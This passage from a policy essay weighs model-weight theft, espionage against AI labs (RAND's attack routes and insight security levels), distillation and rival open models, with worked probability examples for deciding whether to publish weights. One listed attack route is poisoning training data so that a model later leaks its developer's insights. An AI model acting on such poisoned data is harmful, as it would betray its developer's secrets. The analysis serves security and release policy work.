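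In the scenario, Agent-3 takes up about 10 TB, and OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast connections so that copying the file would take more than three months. That implies a transfer rate of no more than about 1.3 MB per second. By the time China had the whole file, it would have caught up with Agent-3 on its own.

A researcher who had commented on the scenario before publication was less confident, and their best guess was that China would have stolen at least the results of the later training again, and probably the full weights too. Companies were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and compression looked more promising than before, so limits on outgoing data would give less protection. If the thieves could compress 10 TB to 1 TB, they could send the file over the same connection in about nine days, and China would gain most of its two or three months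 after all.

Calendar months also become a poor measure of a lead when AI speeds up research. In Dean's scenario, OpenBrain's best model makes research a thousand times as fast by December 2027. At that speed, two months would equal about 167 years of ordinary research. The contributor's second argument works only if progress is slow enough that a two-month lead is small.

### How open rivals affect security

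Open models may also change how well companies protect their closed ones. In April 2025, Dean expected security to be "less of a priority" that year because DeepSeek had brought open models closer to the leading American models. A company that has less to lose from a theft has less reason to restrict its researchers' access to the weights.

Competition adds to this because, as Brundage observed, strict security slows a company down. If it made research 10 percent slower, a company would lose a little over a month of progress each year. A company with a 12-month lead could tolerate that, but one with a three-month lead would lose more than a third of its lead every year.

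So far, the evidence for this effect is mixed. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek published R1, so a strong open rival didn't stop Anthropic from improving its security. But Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered, and nobody outside the company can tell whether competition influenced that change.

The online essay *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* describes an effect in the other direction, in which better security could encourage countries to race to advanced AI. If a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, winning brings only a short lead and losing isn't so bad. Better security would make winning more valuable and losing worse. The essay presents this effect as plausible but doesn't claim it is likely. By the same reasoning, strong open models should discourage racing, since they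 also shorten the winner's lead. But a free model only a few months behind also gives companies a reason to release their next model sooner, to keep their customers. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

A developer that plans to publish a model has especially little reason to guard it, because it loses little if someone steals the weights shortly before release. But the developer might discover a dangerous ability in its final tests and decide to withhold the model. If security has been weak until then, someone may already have stolen the weights.

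The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses both situations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows. In line with the gap argument, the code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. For any other model, the developer must maintain security until it publishes or securely deletes the weights, even if it intends to publish them.

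The exemption makes sense for an old model that free ones have surpassed in every way. It is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at, say, biology, because the summary of the commitment gives no method for comparing models with different strengths.

### What spies want besides weights

Spies may also want to know how a company builds its models, and publishing the weights reveals only part of that. In July 2026, RAND published the most thorough study of this problem so far. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine how companies could protect this know-how, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights". The term also covers ways to improve a model after its main training or to run it more efficiently.

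These insights are valuable because they reduce the need for chips. According to research the study cites, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. If a rival that was a year behind stole all the newer methods, it could in principle get the same results with about a third of the computing.

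A stolen training method can also improve every model the thief trains later, according to RAND. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it might sell it to someone better equipped.

The study lists 44 attack routes in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier list of 38 routes to model weights, and six are new:

- getting staff to reveal insights in conversation
- learning them from former employees
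- watching or listening from outside the building
- doing the same from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Five of the six involve someone talking, listening or looking, so know-how is much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep a weights file on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and its researchers' memories. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human contact, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party. They judged several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for amateurs. The study also finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the central idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, is simple enough to leak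 in an overheard phone call.

Limits on outgoing data don't help prevent the theft of secrets. Dean estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own figures, 1 KB a month for secrets and 2 TB for weights, differ by a factor of two billion. Even under the tight cap of 100 kB per second considered earlier, 1 KB would take a hundredth of a second to send.

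RAND defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), one for each of the five grades of attacker above. Each level includes the measures of the lower levels and the matching protections for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices for intrusions |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, and exit procedures for departing staff |
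| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, and no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Rooms shielded against eavesdropping, strict travel rules, and false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Isolated facilities, no remote work on protected insights, and living quarters on site |

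Compartments matter most in this scheme, because a spy who joins one team learns only what that team knows. They also hinder AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams. At the higher levels, a company has to restrict its researchers as well as its computers, and many of the best researchers could find work elsewhere. Most experts from the intelligence world considered the physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

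The study draws on only 20 experts, and its main workshop took place in May 2025, 14 months before publication. It also does not estimate how much damage stealing a particular insight would do. It is therefore better evidence about the ways know-how leaks than about how much spies want it.

### How publishing weights affects demand for know-how

Brookings notes that developers of open-weight models keep their methods private. A rival doesn't need to steal a model whose weights are public, but it may still want the methods to build the next one. The weights reveal only some of those methods, so spies might turn to people and documents, which are easier targets.

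Open weights can also make some stolen know-how more useful. RAND notes that small teams can cheaply apply methods for improving a finished model to one that anyone can download. A group that couldn't train its own model would have little use for a stolen method of this kind unless it had a good open model, on which it could try the method the same week. So publishing weights without methods could increase the number of people who want a closed company's secrets.

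If a developer publishes its methods along with its weights, nobody has a reason to steal them. Similar secrets at other companies also become less valuable, because their rivals can now read about an alternative. But this doesn't reduce the incentive to steal anything better that a closed company has discovered since. Publishing both methods and weights would therefore discourage spying more than publishing weights alone, but it would also help every competitor build stronger models.

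### Spying before and after open releases

Public evidence does not show whether open release increases or decreases spying. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so researchers cannot compare thefts before and after a major release such as Llama 3.1.

Known cases involving know-how date from both before and after the big open releases. Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA. He is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

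The latest case came when strong open models were easy to get. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). A judge has set the trial for 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

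If the allegation is true, somebody thought OpenAI's conversations were worth recording three months after Moonshot published K3. The allegation also fits RAND's view that conversations are a target in their own right. But a single case can't show whether there would have been more or less spying without good open models.

Distillation offers more evidence about demand. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation…* (2026), accuses several makers of the world's best open models of distilling U.S. companies' models. If the agencies are right, having their own open models didn't end these companies' interest in closed ones.

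This is only weak evidence about theft, because distillation is much cheaper and less risky than breaking into a data centre. A company might distil a model to gain two months but not risk espionage for the same gain, as the gap argument would predict. Distillation may even replace some thefts, because it gives rivals much of what they want through an ordinary account.

A simple count of cases would be hard to interpret even if the list were complete. Frontier models have become far more valuable since 2022, and companies and governments now look harder for spies. Both changes would increase the number of known cases, whatever effect open release had.

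AI companies could run a better test with their own security records. If the gap argument is right, attempts to steal a closed model should fall after an open model matches it, while attempts to steal the company's newest internal model should not. Until a company runs this test, an analyst has good reason to lower q<sub>theft</sub> for models that open ones have already matched, but little reason to lower it for a model that is still ahead.

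## Combining the estimates in a release decision

With a probability for each route, an analyst can use the formula for added access to compare what a release would change for different groups. Suppose a developer has a new closed frontier model and is deciding whether to publish its weights. The analyst looks one year ahead and uses these inputs, all of them illustrative:

- a 30 percent chance that a leading state steals the weights
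- a 10 percent chance that the weights become public if the state steals them
- a 60 percent chance that another developer publishes a comparable open model

### One model over one year

If the routes are independent, the state ends the year without the capability only if it fails to steal the model and nobody else publishes an equivalent:

0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28

Publication would therefore add 28 percentage points to the state's chance of having the capability. An ordinary user, who could be a doctor, a programmer or a criminal, has no way to steal the model. Theft helps that user only if the weights then become public, which has a chance of 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent:

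0.97 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39

Publication adds 39 points for the ordinary user. If no rival were going to publish a comparable model, it would add 70 points for the state and 97 for the user.

With no risk of theft, publication would add 40 points for both the state and everyone else. The risk of theft therefore reduces what publication adds by 12 points for the state, but by only about one point for everyone else. The rival open model reduces it by 42 points for the state and 58 for everyone else. In this example, disagreement about the risk of theft would mostly affect the estimate for the state, while disagreement about rival open models would affect both estimates.

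### How far each input has to move

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Points added for the state | Points added for an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 39 |
| No theft | 40 | 40 |
| Theft at 90% | 4 | 36 |
| Publication after theft at 50% | 28 | 34 |
| Rival open model at 30% | 49 | 68 |
| Rival open model at 90% | 7 | 10 |
| No rival open model | 70 | 97 |

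Suppose "it would spread anyway" means that publication adds less than five percentage points. For the state, this is true if the chance of theft exceeds about 88 percent or the chance of a rival model exceeds about 93 percent. For an ordinary user, it is true if the chance of a rival model exceeds about 95 percent, or if the chance of theft multiplied by the chance of publication afterwards exceeds 87.5 percent (for example, if both are 95 percent).

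An 88 percent chance of theft within a year is far above the 4 to 19 percent per company that the Metaculus forecast implied. The true figure could still be higher than 30 percent for a model that a state badly wants. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that in December 2026 the Financial Times cited reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had excluded state attackers who use previously unknown flaws from the scope of its safeguards. This is good evidence that a capable state could succeed, but it doesn't show how soon one will.

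If both companies are below SL3, criminals might also be able to steal the model. If they had a 5 percent chance of stealing it and would publish it half the time, open release would add 38 points for an ordinary user, down from 39.

The 95 percent threshold for a rival model is much more realistic, at least for general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average open-model lag at four months on its combined index. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven. The essay *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on tests with public ones. All of these lags are shorter than a year, so 60 percent is probably too low for a typical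 frontier model.

The estimate may be too high for a particular dangerous ability. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its open model K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A rival can therefore match a closed model in general but still be weaker in the ability that made the closed model's developer hesitate. Chinese policy could also change. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government had not yet decided how to balance open releases against control. And AISI warned that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the big jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5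 made in April.

An analyst worried about one such ability might reasonably use 30 percent instead of 60. Publication would then add 68 points for an ordinary user, so the claim that "it would spread anyway" would be plainly false.

### When the routes are linked

The calculation so far treats theft and the release of a rival model as independent, but they probably aren't. Suppose the chances are still 30 percent for theft and 60 percent for a rival release. If the state steals the model only in cases where a rival also publishes one, perhaps because it passes what it stole to companies that publish their models, the theft makes no difference by the end of the year. Publication then adds 40 percentage points to the state's chance of having such a model. If the state steals only when no rival model appears, because it doesn't need to steal what it can download, publication adds just 10 points.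 For an ordinary user, publication adds 40 points in the first case and 37 in the second.

The chance that a rival releases a comparable open model also depends on what the developer does instead of publishing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a rival model is more likely when the developer sells access to its own model than when it keeps that model for internal use. Suppose keeping the model internal lowers the chance of a rival model to 40 percent. Publication then adds 42 percentage points for the state and 58 for the ordinary user. A developer estimating what publication would add must therefore first choose which alternative to compare it with.

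### Counting months

The measure of added access at the end of the year doesn't account for how much sooner people get the model. If a rival were certain to publish an equivalent model in six months, publishing now would add no access at the end of the year, even though everyone would have had the capability six months earlier.

The inputs can be converted into months if the risk is constant through the year. The state's chance of still lacking the capability after *t* months is then 0.28<sup>t/12</sup>. Adding this up over the year gives the average time that publication saves the state:

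12 × 0.72 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 6.8 months

The same calculation gives an ordinary user a gain of about 7.8 months. The state gains nearly as many months as everyone else, although the difference looked large in points, at 28 for the state and 39 for everyone else. The state might not steal the model until late in the year, so publication would give it the model sooner.

The value of those months depends on how defenders and attackers use them. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good. But attackers can also move quickly. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

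### From access to consequences

Access can lead to good or harm, so the next step is to give each group a weight for what it would do with the model:

value of release = (added access × good) − (added access × harm), summed over all groups

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a fuller version of this calculation. It multiplies each group's added access by how useful the model would be to that group, then by how much harm or protection the group produces with each unit of capability. A group with good alternatives can still gain more from release than one with none. In one example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers, so release adds 0.68 units of capability for attackers and 0.61 for defenders.

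The benefits in this sum should include only those that require the weights. A hospital that can use the model through an API gains privacy and control from publication, but it already has access to the model's abilities. A criminal whose requests the API would block gains much more. The case for publication is therefore weaker when paid access is widely available, and stronger when hosts refuse legitimate work, as they refused Hugging Face's investigators.

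### Two readers with the same probabilities

Two people could accept every probability in the worked example and still disagree about who would do the most harm. In invented units, both think malicious actors could do 100 units of harm with the model and everyone else could do 90 units of good. One fears hostile states and assigns 80 units of the harm to the state, while the other assigns 80 to lone attackers.

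| | Fears hostile states | Fears lone attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the state | 0.28 × 80 = 22.4 | 0.28 × 20 = 5.6 |
| Harm from lone attackers | 0.39 × 20 = 7.8 | 0.39 × 80 = 31.2 |
| Good from everyone else | 0.39 × 90 = 35.1 | 0.39 × 90 = 35.1 |
| Value of release | +4.9 | −1.7 |

The person who fears states would publish the model, while the person who fears lone attackers would withhold it. States have the best chance of getting the model even if it is withheld, so publishing it increases their access the least.

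The first person's conclusion depends heavily on the chance of theft. With these weightings, publication is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 14 percent for someone who fears states, or about 53 percent for someone who fears lone attackers. Commey proves that a simple model like this has at most one such threshold and may have none. If lone attackers would do more harm than everyone else would do good, no chance of theft is high enough to justify publication.

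The rival open model doesn't change either threshold, because it shrinks every entry in the table by the same proportion. At 90 percent instead of 60, the two totals would be about +1.2 and −0.4. A rival model therefore lowers the stakes but doesn't settle the decision, and any fixed cost, such as extra testing before an irreversible release, matters more. The entries shrink equally only if the rival is equally good for every purpose. A rival without hacking skills, for instance, would replace more of the benefits than of the harms.

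People disagree about how to weigh these estimates. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing and expertise. Tse and several of the others work at the safety organisation Concordia AI, and the rest work at Z.ai, which publishes such models. Their argument is plausible for retraining but weaker for ordinary use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

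Alexander gives lone attackers a low weight for a different reason. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that the median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group kills no one, and that governments would clamp down after the first small AI-assisted attack. He acknowledges that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because such attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast. Lambert gives defenders a high weight, arguing in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that restricting open models could leave them less prepared.

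Developers can easily weight the estimates to justify a decision they have already made. Zhang recommends that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. Deciding in advance how to weight the estimates would help in the same way. Commey shows how much such choices matter by comparing four options across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access came out best in 8 percent of them when the inputs could vary only a little and in 32 percent when they could vary widely. These percentages depend on the inputs Commey chose, so they aren't the probability that controlled access is right.

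### What a likely theft argues for

A high chance of theft is compatible with at least four policies, and each needs a further premise.

Improving security makes sense if the developer can make theft less likely without spending or slowing down more than it is willing to. If the chance of theft in the example falls from 30 to 10 percent, withholding the model keeps the capability from the state 36 percent of the time instead of 28. If no rival model were coming, it would do so 90 percent of the time instead of 70. Security therefore helps most with capabilities that nobody else is about to publish. RAND thinks that sufficient protection will require much more investment than companies are on course to make, and the newsletter AI Lab Watch argues that SL5 would slow a company so much that none will adopt it alone. If that is right, developers will accept SL5 only if competitors or governments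 act together.

Not training the model is the right choice if the harm from theft outweighs the model's benefits and other developers wouldn't soon build the same thing. In the example, the state has a 72 percent chance of having the capability after a year if the developer trains the model and withholds it, and a 60 percent chance, through a rival, if the developer doesn't train it. The developer would give up all the model's benefits to reduce the risk by 12 percentage points, or somewhat more if the rival would have distilled the model.

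Jordan makes a commercial version of this argument in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasoning that nobody should invest heavily in advanced AI that states would immediately steal. Jordan is therefore puzzled that OpenAI could still raise $40 billion. Investors may expect to make their money before a theft matters, or expect the thief to be a state that won't compete for the company's customers. Either way, the threat of theft has not stopped companies from training frontier models.

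A delayed release follows if defenders will use the delay. Suppose the developer gives selected defenders the model six months before publishing it. Commey derives the chance that they have their protections in place before the adversary gets the capability and before publication:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Here μ is one divided by the average number of years defenders need, λ is the yearly rate at which the adversary finds another route, and τ is the length of the delay in years. A 72 percent chance of access within a year corresponds to a λ of about 1.27. If defenders need five months on average, they have a 55 percent chance of finishing in time. If they need two years, the chance is only 17 percent. When theft is likely, λ is higher and the delay is less useful against the thief, but the delay can still protect against everyone who has to wait for publication.

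Releasing the weights so that others aren't left behind is justified if the state's exclusive possession would be dangerous and wide access would reduce that danger by more than the harm other attackers would do. When the state is certain to have the model either way, its own gain from publication can be left out of the calculation. Defenders' gains then have to outweigh the additional misuse and the loss of any ability to recall the model. There must also be a reason why hosted access for defenders wouldn't be enough. Özcan and colleagues recommend tiers of release between fully open and fully closed, and a developer could use one of these to help defenders without giving the weights to everyone.

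Theft alone therefore can't show that publication is harmless or that security is a waste of money.

### Common mistakes

Each of these mistakes makes publication seem to matter less than it does. The third row is based on illustrative assumptions that a company has a 50 percent chance of any breach in a year and that one breach in ten reaches the weights.

| Mistake | What the analyst does | Points added, with the mistake | Points added, corrected |
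|---|---|---|---|
| Treating one thief as everyone | Assumes that a certain theft by the state gives ordinary users the model | 0 for an ordinary user | 36 |
| Treating "eventually" as "now" | Uses the one-year figures for a decision about the next three months | 39 for an ordinary user | 79 |
| Treating any breach as a theft of weights | Enters 50% for theft instead of 5% | 20 for the state | 38 |
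| Counting a route twice | Enters the same open model at 60% as a rival and again at 60% as a product of distillation | 16 for an ordinary user | 39 |

The 4 percent yearly leak rate estimated earlier already includes leaks that follow a theft. An analyst who uses it shouldn't also add the 3 percent from the worked example, because that would count those leaks twice.

Another mistake is to accept a rival's model as the baseline without checking it. By October 2025, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had safety frameworks that referred to competitors' models in this way, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). A company that relaxes its safeguards on this basis has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that a second such model wouldn't add to the total risk.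 The last condition often fails, because some harms grow with the number of users and because people can combine models with different strengths.

Even an accurate baseline can mislead if it moves with every release. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5 percent over what existing models allow. Each developer could call its contribution small, but after ten releases the risk would be 63 percent higher than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk. One way to do that is to also compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023, which *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*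 calls a "pre-AI" baseline.
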